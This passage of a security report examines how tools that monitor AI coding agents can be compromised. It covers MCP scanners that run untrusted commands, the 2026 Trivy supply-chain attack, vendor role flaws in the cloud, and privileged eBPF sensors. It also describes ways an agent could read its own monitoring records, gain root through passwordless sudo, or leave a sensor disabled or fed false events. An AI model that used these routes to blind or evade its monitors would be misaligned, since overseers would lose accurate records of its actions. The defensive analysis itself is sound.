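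A kernel sensor that records only system calls lacks the context to tell an authorised upload from a theft. A sensor can also record prompts, as AgentSight does, but it then relies on the same text as the harness log. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that rules about destinations can stop a transfer to an unlisted address but can't tell which data a program sends to an approved one. Harness logs contain what a tool returned, but not everything its code did. Better software can reduce the errors in any of these records, but it can't recover events they never included.

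To separate the 21 confirmed cases from the 561 authorised ones among Snowflake's 610, reviewers needed evidence of who had permission to do what. More complete records of the machine would not have settled most of the cases. Snowflake now plans to give its detector information about ownership, authorisation and the scope of each request before it raises an alarm.

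## What scanners can reach, and what happens when one is compromised

Giving a monitor better context usually means giving it more access. Snowflake's detector, for example, can only know who owns each system and who may use it if it can read the records that contain this information. Configuration scanners also need files, keys or cloud permissions to work, and some run code from the files they inspect. Wiz argues that an intruder can take over a sensor and gain its privileges, whereas a scanner leaves nothing on the machine to take over. That is true of the machine being scanned, but an intruder could still take over the scanner wherever it runs.

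### Scans that run what they inspect

To list a local MCP server's tools, Snyk's Agent Scan starts the server with the command in the configuration file. This adds little risk for servers a developer already uses, because the harness runs the same commands. The risk is greater with a file the developer hasn't decided to trust, such as one in a repository downloaded from a stranger. The scanner runs the command in that file with the developer's own permissions before reporting whether it is safe.

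Version 0.4.3 of the scanner ran the commands that start the servers without asking. Jonathan Santilli (*Execute First, Ask Never*, 2026) found that it neither showed the commands to the user nor limited what they could do. It also hid the servers' output by default, so a harmful command could finish while the developer saw only a message that the server had failed to start.

Santilli, a former Snyk employee, reported the problem on February 28, 2026. Snyk reproduced it on April 9 and closed the report on April 15 as an accepted risk, with a $100 reward. It compared the behaviour to that of its older command-line tool, which also runs code while identifying a project's dependencies. Santilli replied that running build software is part of that tool's job, whereas people use Agent Scan to decide whether to run a command at all. Snyk reopened the report on April 16 and promised that day to ask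 for consent, show the servers' output and document the risk.

Snyk's documentation now describes all three changes. Before an interactive scan starts each local server, it shows the server's name, command and environment variables, with the variables' values hidden. The scanner never starts a server the user has declined. Snyk also advises scanning untrusted files inside a container, virtual machine or other disposable environment.

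The approval prompt helps most when a command looks suspicious. The malicious postmark-mcp package would have appeared as an ordinary `npx` command, and most developers would probably have approved it. A sandbox protects better because it limits what the server can reach, provided nobody copies real credentials into it. But some servers won't start without a working key, and then the scanner gets no list of tools to check.

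Automated scans have nobody to answer the prompt. For these, Snyk provides the option `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers`, which starts every server in the file. Snyk tells customers to use it only where somebody has already verified the commands. That restriction is awkward for a team that wants to scan every change a developer submits, because such a scan should catch new commands that nobody has verified.

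Santilli recommends that scanners only read the configuration file by default and start servers only when the user asks. A scanner that never contacts a server usually can't read its tool descriptions, so it will miss instructions hidden in them, though it can still report a missing version number. Santilli writes that almost every MCP security tool he has examined has some form of the same problem, but he gives no count.

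### Data sent to the scanning service

Agent Scan also sends data off the machine. When Santilli ran it with no arguments, it found the MCP servers in his Cursor settings, started them and contacted Snyk's analysis service without asking. He saw the service return an error for too many requests, which proves that the scanner contacted it but doesn't show what was sent. According to Snyk's documentation, the scanner shares skills, agent applications, tool names and tool descriptions. Snyk says it does not store or log the contents and results of tool calls.

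Descriptions of public tools are rarely secret, but a skill that a company wrote for its own staff may describe internal systems or release procedures, or contain a password left in by mistake. A user can exclude skills from the analysis with `--no-skills`. The `inspect` command prints tool descriptions without verifying them, which should avoid sending them to Snyk, but it still starts the servers. A company that objects to both starting the servers and sending data to Snyk needs a scanner that works only on local files.

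### How a compromised scanner spread in March 2026

Many companies run scanners in a build pipeline, a series of automated jobs that test, package and publish software whenever developers change it. Some of these jobs need secrets, such as the key for publishing a package or deploying to a cloud account. A scanner in the pipeline installs nothing on the company's servers, but it may have access to keys that control them.

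Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. According to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's pipeline in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19 the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also tampered with `trivy-action` and `setup-trivy`, two pipeline steps that other projects use to install and run the scanner.

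The attackers changed 76 of the 77 version tags in `trivy-action`. A tag is a label that points to a particular version of the code, and whoever controls the repository can usually move it. Pipelines that used one of the changed tags therefore received malicious code, even if they had used the same tag for months. The code collected secrets and then ran a normal scan, so the job appeared to have worked.

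Aqua Security identified the attack about three hours after it began and removed the malicious files. But the attackers got back in, and on March 22 they published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public store of packaged software. Aqua says it has no indication that the attack affected its commercial products.

The attackers used the stolen credentials to reach Checkmarx, another company that sells code-scanning tools. Checkmarx (2026) says they entered its GitHub repositories on March 19 through the Trivy compromise, and that malicious versions of its tools appeared on March 23. One of the affected tools was the pipeline step for KICS, an open-source scanner that checks the files defining a company's cloud infrastructure, much as an agent scanner checks the files defining an agent. According to Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, the attackers had redirected 35 of the step's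 tags.

Checkmarx removed the files and replaced the credentials it believed were exposed. On March 30 the attackers copied data from its repositories. On April 22 they used credentials they still held to publish a second set of malicious tools, including a KICS image, and on April 25 criminals published the copied data. A malicious Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins, a program that runs build pipelines, followed on May 9, seven weeks after the original theft. Checkmarx thinks access gained in March made this possible too.

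The attack reached AI software on March 24 through LiteLLM, a gateway that lets an application use models from many providers. Its Python package was downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026). In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say they believe a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a security check in LiteLLM's pipeline and stole the credentials for publishing releases. Attackers then uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

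These versions searched the machines that installed them for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that some people may have received them indirectly, through agent frameworks or MCP servers that depend on LiteLLM without pinning a version. A developer who installed such an MCP server that morning could have had every key on the laptop stolen. The gateway's official Docker image was unaffected because its build pinned its dependencies.

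CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reports that the European Commission received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. On March 19 the attackers obtained a key to the Amazon Web Services account behind the `europa.eu` websites and began searching for more secrets the same day. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts on March 24 and secured the key the next day.

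On March 28 an extortion group published the stolen data, 91.7 GB compressed and about 340 GB uncompressed. It included names, email addresses and some email content. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. The key gave the attackers management rights over other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they had moved into those accounts, and they didn't alter any websites. CERT-EU has high confidence in the link to Trivy, citing the timing, the attackers' interest in cloud credentials and the Commission's use of a compromised version.

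There were many other victims. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimated that the campaign affected more than 1,000 online-software environments (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*).

None of the compromised scanners was built to check AI agents, and any other program in the same pipeline jobs could have stolen the same secrets. But an agent scanner that checks every change also runs in the pipeline. The tool the Commission used needed no sensor on its web servers, but this did not protect the Commission, because the tool could reach a key to the account that hosted the servers.

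### Fixed versions and waiting periods

Dholakia and Jaff name three causes of LiteLLM's loss, each with its own remedy. The pipeline used Trivy without pinning its version, the publishing credentials were permanent, and every job shared one environment.

Pinning a version takes more care here than with the npm packages in Red Hat's survey, because the owner of a GitHub repository can move a tag to different code, while an npm version number always refers to the same release. Aqua Security therefore tells users to identify a pipeline step by its full commit hash. The hash is computed from the code and its history, so an attacker can't change the code and keep the same hash. Users couldn't rely on GitHub's "Immutable" badge instead, because it also appeared beside the malicious versions.

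Agent scanners need the same care. Snyk's quick-start instructions run Agent Scan with `uvx snyk-agent-scan@latest`, which asks for the newest release.

Pinning a version helps only if that version was safe when somebody chose it, and waiting before adopting a new release makes that more likely. The table shows how long the main malicious releases were available to users, according to Aqua, Wiz, LiteLLM, Checkmarx and Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

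| Software | Period of risk in 2026 (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| `trivy-action` pipeline step | March 19, 17:43 to March 20, 05:40 | 12 hours |
| `setup-trivy` pipeline step | March 19, 17:43 to 21:44 | 4 hours |
| Trivy program, version 0.69.4 | March 19, 18:22 to 21:42 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub, several versions | March 19, 18:24 to March 23, 01:36 | 3 days 7 hours |
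| KICS pipeline step | March 23, 12:58 to 16:50 | 4 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 24, from 10:39 | About 40 minutes |
| KICS image on Docker Hub | April 22, 12:31 to 12:59 | 28 minutes |
| Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins | May 9, 01:25 to May 10, 08:47 | 31 hours |

Despite its 40-minute figure, LiteLLM asks anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check their version. Even so, a one-day wait would have kept out most of the new releases in the table. It would have been less effective against the redirected tags, because the versions they named looked years old. Aqua's commercial product, which takes code from the open-source Trivy only after a similar delay and a security review, never included the malicious release.

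Few companies wait that long. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 60% of organisations were running at least one software dependency less than 24 hours old. The report draws on data from thousands of Datadog's customers. Datadog sells security software, but customers can follow its advice to wait without buying anything.

### Short-lived credentials and isolated jobs

Instead of storing a permanent cloud key, a pipeline can prove its identity to the cloud provider at the start of each job and receive a credential that soon expires. The repeated break-ins at Aqua and Checkmarx are good evidence for this approach. Both companies tried to replace their exposed credentials but missed some, and a short-lived credential stops working even if it is overlooked.

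Use of short-lived credentials varies widely by cloud provider. Among organisations that deploy from GitHub's pipelines, Datadog found that 54% of those using AWS relied only on short-lived credentials in September 2026, up from 37% two years earlier. The figures were 22% for Google Cloud and 5% for Azure. Many of the rest use both short-lived and permanent credentials, so a stolen permanent key may still work.

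A thief can still do damage with a credential that lasts only an hour. The attackers who targeted the Commission used their stolen key to create another one for an existing user. If a short-lived credential can be used to create permanent keys, a thief may need only a few minutes to make one. The job's permissions therefore matter as much as the lifetime of its credentials.

The third remedy is to keep the scanner away from the secrets. LiteLLM is splitting its pipeline into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, each in its own environment. A scanner needs to read the source code but doesn't need the publishing key. If the scan job holds only source code, a compromised scanner can steal or misreport the code but can't publish a release. This also protects against an undiscovered malicious version, which neither a version number nor a waiting period can guarantee. LiteLLM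 released a clean version from its new pipeline on March 30.

Checkmarx also advises customers to restrict outgoing connections from pipeline jobs to an approved list. In the Trivy attack, this would have blocked the upload to the attackers' main address. But the malware had a fallback that used the victim's own GitHub account, and pipelines usually need access to GitHub. As one remedy for a compromised scanner, CERT-EU recommends runtime monitoring of pipelines for unexpected connections and unusual use of secrets.

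### What a cloud scanner's role permits

Isolation removes access that a scanner doesn't need, but a scanner that checks a cloud account still needs access to it. On AWS, it usually gets this through a cross-account role, a set of permissions that the customer creates and allows the vendor's account to use. The vendor's software requests temporary credentials for the role for each scan, so the customer never has to hand over a permanent key.

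The permissions the role needs depend on the type of scan. An inventory such as ServiceNow's needs only list and read permissions. Disk scanning needs more, because the scanner works from snapshots, the temporary disk copies that Wiz also uses. According to CodeAnt AI's *VM Scanning*, the role needs permission to create, label and delete snapshots. CodeAnt AI's configuration checks are read-only, so customers have to add these write permissions to the role before the scanner can scan disks.

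Microsoft's scanner role for AWS can delete only snapshots tagged as created by Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which should stop it from deleting a customer's backups by mistake. This restriction doesn't apply to its rights to create and copy snapshots, change who may use them, or add and remove tags. Someone who took over the role might be able to tag other snapshots and then delete them, so the restriction protects better against accidents than against an intruder. For encrypted disks, the scanner also needs permission to use the encryption keys.

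Other roles grant broader access. Microsoft's configuration scanner has a separate role that can read all resources except billing and similar records. Tenable's *AWS IAM Role for Agentless Assessment* specifies AWS's general read-only policy, plus permission to read data from any disk snapshot in the account.

A copied disk contains whatever the machine has saved, which can include source code, access keys and Claude Code's session files if a coding agent runs there. An agentless scanner can therefore read nearly all the saved files that a sensor with root rights can, and may be able to do so on every machine in the account, but it can't read the machine's memory. An attacker who takes over the scanner vendor's account may be able to read many customers' disks without accessing any of their machines.

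### The confused deputy

A vendor can also misuse its access without being compromised. Suppose Companies A and B use the same monitoring vendor. Company A creates a role that trusts the vendor's AWS account and enters the role's full name on the vendor's website. Someone at Company B enters Company A's role name as if it were Company B's. The name may be easy to guess, because vendors often suggest the same one to every customer.

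The vendor's software now requests access to Company A's role on behalf of Company B. AWS confirms that the request comes from the vendor's account and grants access. The vendor scans Company A and shows the results to Company B. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* takes its title from the standard name for this kind of mistake, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person.

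The remedy is an external ID, a value that the vendor generates for each customer and includes in every request. Company A adds a condition to its role:

`allow if caller = vendor's account AND external ID = Company A's ID`

If Company B enters Company A's role name, the vendor's software sends Company B's ID, so AWS refuses the request. This works only if each ID is unique and customers can't choose or change their own. Otherwise Company B could supply Company A's ID as well. AWS also tells vendors to test each new role without the correct ID. If they still get access, they should not save the role until the customer has fixed the condition that requires the ID.

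### Praetorian's test and later measurements

*AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* (2020), by the security company Praetorian, tested the websites of 90 vendors that connect to customers' AWS accounts and found that just over half mishandled the external ID. Of the 90 vendors, 37% had set it up incorrectly, for example by letting customers edit it. Another 15% displayed an ID that customers couldn't edit, but their servers accepted a different one if the tester altered the request. This is the main study of the problem, but it is more than six years old, so the current rate is uncertain.

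Praetorian excluded vendors that connected only with permanent keys, and it found some of the others through its work for clients, so the 90 were not a random sample. A flaw might reveal little in a product that reads only billing data but could be critical in one that can change a customer's systems. Most of the vendors sold cloud security, and many had paid for security tests for years. Praetorian did not name the vendors with the flaw, but it contacted them, so some have probably fixed it since.

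At least one large vendor still had this problem in 2024. *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong*, by Brandon Evans of SANS, a security training institute, describes a confused-deputy flaw that he and a colleague found in Microsoft Defender for Cloud. The flaw could disclose the security posture of customers' AWS accounts. They reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft rated it critical a month later. This single case doesn't show how common such flaws are.

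Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined the roles that its customers had created for outside vendors and found that 2% did not require an external ID. The average organisation had 10.2 vendor roles, which works out at about one unprotected role for every five organisations. The 2% isn't comparable with Praetorian's earlier 52%, because Praetorian tested vendors' websites rather than customers' roles. Even if a role requires the right ID, the vendor's website may still let another customer supply it. Datadog's 2026 edition has no figure for external IDs, and there is no recent estimate of how many vendors have the flaw Praetorian tested for.

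Excessive permissions are the more common fault in the 2024 data. Datadog found that 10% of vendors' roles let the vendor read all the data in the account or take over the account. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations have given outside parties accounts that can take on highly risky permissions, and that 14% expose more than three-quarters of their cloud resources this way. Datadog's figure is a share of roles, while Tenable's are shares of organisations and cover partners and contractors as well as software vendors. Tenable also sells a product that finds such permissions.

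### Limiting what a vendor can do

An external ID protects one customer from another, but it doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the vendor's whole platform, because the platform will send the correct ID for every customer. SANS therefore advises customers to ask what a vendor could do with its access if it wanted to harm them, and to remove any permission the product can work without. A company that only wants a list of its agents and their settings can refuse the disk-snapshot permissions, but the product then can't search for agents that no platform has registered, because that search depends on reading the disks.

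Security specialists disagree about whether roles are safer than keys. AWS favours roles because their credentials expire after about an hour and the vendor has no permanent key to lose. Praetorian replies that a vendor can renew its access indefinitely, so an intruder inside the vendor can too. It adds that if keys are stolen, the vendor has to tell every customer to replace them, whereas a vendor whose role was misused might decide it doesn't have to tell anyone. In the 2026 thefts, permanent credentials stayed useful to the attackers for weeks, which supports AWS's argument about expiry. Customers can address Praetorian's concern about disclosure by requiring prompt notice in the contract.

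Praetorian also suggests a second condition, under which the role accepts requests only from the vendor's own network. Credentials copied to an attacker's computer would then fail, although an intruder working inside that network could still use them. The customer's activity log records what the role does, but an intruder's scan may look much like a normal one because the scanner reads everything every day.

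Customers should also delete the role when they stop using the product. The vendor can't do this, because the role belongs to the customer's account. Praetorian found that customers often leave roles behind after a free trial. Some vendors prevent confused-deputy attacks only by refusing to connect an AWS account that another customer has already registered. When the trial ends and the vendor removes the registration, the role still works but no longer has that protection.

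## What privileged sensors can reach, and how that access can be reduced

A runtime sensor needs no role in the customer's cloud account, but it holds broad rights on every machine where it runs. AgentSight, the open-source sensor that matches an agent's prompts to its system calls, is a useful example. One way to run it is in a container, which normally isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The README file for AgentSight gives the settings for this, and they remove most of the isolation:

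- `--privileged` gives the container every Linux capability and access to the host's devices.
- `--pid=host` lets it see every process on the host.
- `--network=host` connects it to the host's own network instead of a private one.
- Three read-only folders, `/sys`, `/usr` and `/lib`, let it monitor processes and find the encryption libraries it has to probe.

The `--privileged` setting matters most. *KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 41 capabilities in a privileged container, compared with 14 in a default one. The 41 include the rights to load kernel modules, reboot the machine, set its clock and change its firewall, which *capabilities(7)* lists separately. AgentSight needs none of these to watch an agent, but an intruder who took over the container could use them all. Making the folders read-only prevents accidental changes, but it would hardly slow an intruder with these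 rights.

Commercial sensors run with much the same access. Sysdig gives customers a start-up command with the same three settings. LimaCharlie, another security company, requires them too, along with access to the host's entire file system.

AgentSight can also run directly on the host. If a developer types `sudo agentsight record -- claude`, the probes run as root, but Claude Code keeps the developer's ordinary rights. Zheng and colleagues also provide a live view that turns on eBPF automatically if the developer can use `sudo` without a password. But an agent runs commands as the same user, so it may be able to become root the same way. A company that wants to keep the sensor out of the agent's reach should require a password or start the sensor from a separate account.

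### How Linux divides a sensor's rights

Before Linux 5.8, released in August 2020, a tracing program generally needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a very broad capability. Version 5.8 split off two narrower ones. CAP_BPF lets a process load eBPF programs and create maps, the tables through which those programs share data with ordinary software. CAP_PERFMON lets a process use the kernel's performance-monitoring tools and lets its eBPF programs read any part of the kernel's memory.

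CAP_SYS_ADMIN still includes everything that CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON allow. It also lets an eBPF program write into another program's memory, which the two narrower capabilities don't. A sensor with only those two can therefore change much less than a root process. It can still read a great deal, because data from files and network connections passes through the kernel's memory.

OpenTelemetry's *OBI security, permissions, and capabilities* explains which permissions and capabilities OBI, the project's eBPF sensor, needs. OBI measures the performance of ordinary applications, but it uses the same kinds of probes as AgentSight. The right-hand column of the table lists what else each capability permits.

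| Capability | What OBI uses it for | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_BPF | Loading eBPF programs | Loading any other eBPF program that passes the kernel's checks |
| CAP_PERFMON | Attaching probes to the kernel | Reading any part of the kernel's memory |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Finding functions inside a running program | Reading and changing the memory of any process |
| CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH | Working out the kernel's version | Reading any file, whoever owns it |
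| CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE | Looking up details of processes | Choosing the ID numbers of new processes |
| CAP_NET_RAW | Copying network traffic | Sending forged network packets |
| CAP_NET_ADMIN | Following a request from one service to the next | Changing the firewall and network routes |
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Adding tracking data to the memory of programs written in Go | Mounting disks and many other administrative tasks |

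OBI needs only two of these, CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_RAW, for its simplest network measurements, but it needs the first six to monitor applications. A customer can therefore reduce a sensor's rights by switching off features.

The number of capabilities a sensor has is a poor measure of how much it can reach. OBI needs CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH only to find out which kernel it is running on, yet the same capability would let an intruder read every private key on the disk. CAP_SYS_PTRACE would let the intruder take passwords from a running database's memory or change the database's behaviour. A sensor that needs both capabilities is still very powerful without root.

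A machine's settings can also mean that a sensor needs more privileges. Some versions of Linux, including those based on Debian, restrict performance monitoring so tightly that OBI used to need CAP_SYS_ADMIN on them. According to OpenTelemetry, OBI has had another way to attach most of its probes since version 0.14.0, and only the features that write into an application's memory still need CAP_SYS_ADMIN. This reduction came from a change to the sensor rather than to the customer's settings. However, the example in OpenTelemetry's *Run OBI as a Docker container* starts a privileged container and offers a list of capabilities as the alternative, so anyone who copies the example gives OBI the broader rights.

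A sensor with too few rights may also miss events. If OBI lacks a capability, it prints a warning and tries to continue, but parts of it may fail later. A customer can set `OTEL_EBPF_ENFORCE_SYS_CAPS=1` to make it stop immediately. For a security sensor, stopping is usually better, because an administrator is more likely to notice a sensor that won't start than one with a gap in its records.

### Unused rights in Kubernetes applications

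Many companies run their sensors through Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. The best measurements of excess rights cover Kubernetes applications in general, so they don't show how common the problem is among monitoring tools.

Liu and colleagues examined 150 open-source projects that configure containers. Of these, 112 (74.67%) set no capabilities and so kept the container software's defaults. Only 29 (19.33%) followed the usual security advice to remove every capability and add back the necessary ones.

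The team's program, KubeCap, estimates which capabilities an application needs. It finds the program that the container starts, traces which system calls its code could reach, and checks those calls against rules about which capabilities they require. A language model helped extract those rules from the kernel's source code. In ten projects written in Go, KubeCap classified an average of 54.97% of the capabilities as unnecessary. It would have removed 35 of the 41 capabilities from the one container it classified as fully privileged.

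Liu and colleagues then tested three of the ten projects with the reduced rights, and all three still worked. One was Amazon's networking software for Kubernetes. KubeCap removed CAP_NET_RAW from it but kept CAP_NET_ADMIN and privileged mode, because the software failed without them. Most sensors probably resemble this project more than a typical web application, because they need the most powerful rights. The 54.97% figure also counts every capability equally, although losing CAP_SYS_ADMIN would limit an intruder far more than losing several minor ones.

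Kubernetes has a second set of permissions, which control what an application may do to the cluster, such as reading stored passwords or starting new containers. *EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that 108 third-party applications requested with those their code used. It found excess permissions that an attacker could exploit in 50 of them, and 94.6% of its program's reports were correct. An attacker needs to take over only one of an application's containers to use its excess permissions. This matters for sensors because a company normally runs a copy of the sensor on every machine in the cluster, and each copy may hold the same permissions.

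### A single store of decrypted conversations

If a coding agent opens a settings file that contains a database password, the harness includes the file's contents in the prompt it sends to the model. AgentSight copies the prompt just before encryption, so it records the password too. Because harnesses often resend the earlier conversation with each request, AgentSight may record the same password dozens of times in one session.

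Zheng and colleagues warn that AgentSight's records can include prompts, replies, file paths, network addresses and headers, and tell users to treat them as sensitive. Headers are lines of information sent with a web request, and they often contain the key that identifies the customer to the model's provider. A thief with that key could run up charges on the company's account.

By default, AgentSight saves each recorded session as a database file in the folder where the user started it. For a coding agent, this is often the project folder. The agent may then be able to read the sensor's record of its own work, or a developer may accidentally publish the file with the code. AgentSight's background service keeps its databases in a folder in the user's home directory instead. A company should choose a location that neither the agent nor the developer's ordinary account can read.

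How much risk the store adds depends on the machine. On one developer's laptop, Claude Code already keeps a plain-text record of the same sessions, so AgentSight mostly adds a second copy. On a shared server, ordinary permissions stop users from reading each other's sessions, but a root sensor can collect everyone's sessions in one place. The company creates more copies if it exports the records to a central system or, as in AgentSight's tests, sends them to a second language model for analysis. If an outside company runs that model, that company also receives the decrypted text.

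A program can reduce this risk by searching the captured text for access keys, many of which have a recognisable format, and replacing each with a label before the text is stored. The search has to run after AgentSight has joined the pieces of each reply, or it could miss a key split between two pieces. The label can be a keyed hash, which is a short string computed from the access key and a secret value. An analyst can then tell that the same access key appeared in a file and in a later upload, without being able to read it.

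Redaction works less well on source code, customer records and business plans, which have no standard format. Removing too much also destroys evidence, since an investigator may need to know exactly what an agent sent out. Redaction protects only the stored copy, so an intruder who controls the sensor can still read the original text before redaction.

A company could instead record only processes, files and connections, as Agent-Warden does, and turn on prompt capture when it has reason to investigate a machine. This keeps most conversations out of the store, although the recorded commands can still contain passwords. But the company won't have the prompts from before the investigation unless the harness or the model's provider kept them.

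### Flaws and updates in the sensor itself

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a sensor gains the sensor's rights. Sensors are also unusually exposed to hostile text. If an agent reads a malicious web page, the page's contents go into the next prompt, which AgentSight's root process has to read and reassemble. An attacker who can't reach the machine directly can thus send data to a program that runs as root. Much of AgentSight's code outside the kernel is written in Rust, which prevents many common memory errors but not mistakes in a program's logic.

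An attacker could also gain access through a sensor's updates. AgentSight's quick-start instructions download the newest release without naming a version, and its recording command then runs the program with `sudo`. If someone published a malicious release, new users would give it root rights the first time they recorded a session. OpenTelemetry tells users to pin OBI to a numbered release rather than use the labels `main` and `latest`.

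A digital signature on each release lets the customer confirm that the file came from the publisher and hasn't been changed since. It doesn't help if attackers control the publisher's release process, as they did in the Trivy compromise, because the malicious version may carry a valid signature. Fixing the version number and waiting before installing new releases help with sensors for the same reasons as with scanners, but delaying security fixes is more dangerous in a program that runs as root.

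Dividing the sensor into separate programs limits the damage from a single flaw. A small privileged program can load the eBPF probes, while a second program with ordinary rights reads the events, joins the text and sends the results over the network. The hostile text then reaches only the second program. Linux supports this arrangement because a process that permanently gives up a capability normally can't get it back without starting another program that carries it.

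This is harder for a sensor that captures prompts. AgentSight has to attach probes to the copy of the encryption library inside each agent's program. A new agent or a new version may arrive at any time, so some part of the sensor must keep the right to attach probes for as long as it runs.

The same reasoning favours separating the part that records from the part that blocks. An intruder who takes over the recorder can leak data, but one who takes over the blocker can also stop the company's own software. If the blocker accepts only rules that an administrator has approved, an intruder who controls the recorder can't use it to shut down a production server. But the two parts must share information to enforce rules that depend on earlier events. ContractWarden, for example, cuts off a process's network access after it has read a secret file, so its blocker needs a record of what the process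 has read, and a false record could trigger a block or prevent one.

### How safe the kernel's eBPF checker is

The kernel's verifier checks each eBPF program once, before it runs, by following the possible paths through it. After that, the kernel largely trusts the program. *SoK*, a 2025 review of eBPF's memory safety by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, points out that helpers, the kernel functions an eBPF program may call, generally don't check the program's requests again. A mistake in the verifier can therefore expose the whole kernel.

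Huang and colleagues trace such mistakes to three weaknesses in the verifier. Some of its checks contain errors, particularly the shortcuts that save time by skipping paths that look the same as earlier ones. It also lacks some necessary checks. Finally, it examines only the eBPF program, so it can miss a memory error inside a helper that the program calls.

It also examines each program separately, although several programs that are safe individually can together use more memory than the kernel has set aside for them. This matters on busy servers, such as those at Meta, which each run more than 50 eBPF programs.

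*Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF* (Brown, 2024) summarises two outside reports that the eBPF Foundation commissioned in 2024. In one, the security company ControlPlane studied how an attacker might misuse eBPF and concluded that its built-in protections make it generally very secure. ControlPlane advised companies to give eBPF programs only the permissions they need, keep kernels up to date and prevent ordinary users from loading eBPF programs.

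NCC Group, another security company, reviewed the verifier's source code. The most serious flaw it found let an attacker with enough privilege read and change any part of the kernel's memory. The kernel's developers have since fixed it. NCC Group praised the developers for finding and fixing bugs quickly, but recommended that they simplify the most complex functions and document what the verifier should guarantee.

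Mulligan's *Strengthening eBPF Security* reports that a follow-up audit by STAR Labs found 14 flaws, of which eight were high risk, two medium and four low. They included ways to get an unsafe program past the verifier, leaks of kernel memory and a timing error that could corrupt memory. When Mulligan wrote, no later than April 2026, the kernel's developers had fixed two of the low-risk flaws and were still working on the other 12.

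STAR Labs also examined the compilers that turn approved eBPF programs into machine code, and found no flaws that an attacker could exploit independently of the verifier. Mulligan sits on the eBPF Foundation's board and works for a company whose products use eBPF. He therefore has a reason to present the technology favourably, so his report of eight serious flaws is more credible than the reassurances around it.

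Automated testing has found the same weakness. Huang and colleagues count 325 memory-error bugs that a program called Syzbot had reported in the kernel's eBPF code since 2016, all triggered by test programs that had passed the verifier. More than half of the bugs dated from 2023 or later, and 45 of those were still unfixed. The rise doesn't prove that eBPF is getting less safe, since testing has also improved.

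### What the 1.62–3.74% figure measures

Huang and colleagues also estimated how many memory operations in public eBPF programs are potentially unsafe. They counted an operation as safe if their analysis could prove that it stayed within the memory set aside for it, treated the data as the right type, and didn't use memory before the kernel had assigned it or after the kernel had taken it back. They couldn't prove this for 1.62% to 3.74% of the operations, an average of 37 to 85 per program.

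The range exists because eBPF programs often use data whose size is set elsewhere in the kernel, and that size wasn't available to the analysis. The lower figure counts operations that would be unsafe whatever the size, and the upper figure adds those that might be shown to be safe if the size were known. Neither figure is a rate of exploitable flaws, because an operation that can't be proved safe may never go wrong.

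| Programs | Number tested | Share of operations not proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| Public eBPF programs | 157 | 1.62–3.74% |
| eBPF programs that trigger known kernel bugs | 102 | 7.16–10.25% |
| Ordinary programs in C | Not given | 8.81% |

The public programs were 31 from the Linux kernel and 126 from BCC, a popular collection of eBPF tools. They are fairly simple and come from experienced developers, so a large commercial sensor could do better or worse. eBPF compares well with C, especially in absolute numbers, since the web server nginx alone has 58,347 operations that the analysis couldn't prove safe. But an error in an eBPF program can corrupt the kernel, while one in nginx usually affects a single process with limited rights.

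The percentages describe honest programs, but an attacker would write a malicious one and would need permission to load it. On a machine where ordinary users can't load eBPF programs, an agent with a developer's rights can't attack the verifier this way. Huang and colleagues note that administrators can turn this restriction off, and that some vendors rely on having it off because their products are then easier to install. A company that runs agents should therefore confirm that the restriction is on.

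A sensor, by contrast, always has permission to load eBPF programs. If it runs as root, a verifier flaw gives an intruder little extra, because root can already load code into the kernel. But the flaw matters much more if the company has limited the sensor to CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON, because it could turn those rights into full control. Reducing a sensor's capabilities therefore protects the machine only as long as the verifier works, so prompt kernel updates are also needed.

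Researchers have proposed confining each eBPF program to its own region of memory, so that even if it gets past the verifier, it can't touch the rest of the kernel. Some designs use features of particular processors, and others add checks to the program's code. Huang and colleagues found that these designs mainly stop direct access. An attacker may still be able to pass a false address to a kernel helper function, which then makes the harmful change. About 59% of the unproven operations in public programs involved memory that the programs share with the kernel, where confinement helps least.

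### When the sensor's reports can't be trusted

In past attacks, intruders have disabled security sensors or used them for their own purposes. An agent with ordinary rights can't alter a kernel sensor, but an intruder or agent that has gained root access may be able to stop it, change it or feed it false events. The records can then look normal while something harmful is happening.

Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, describes a test in which his company played the attacker. The target's security staff didn't notice the malicious activity, because the eBPF program that should have logged system calls had been silently switched off. Fuhriman argues that signatures and the verifier can't prevent this, since both check a program before it starts and don't detect later changes to it in memory. He adds that companies increasingly let AI systems act on sensor data automatically, so a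 false record can lead to a wrong decision before anyone reviews it.

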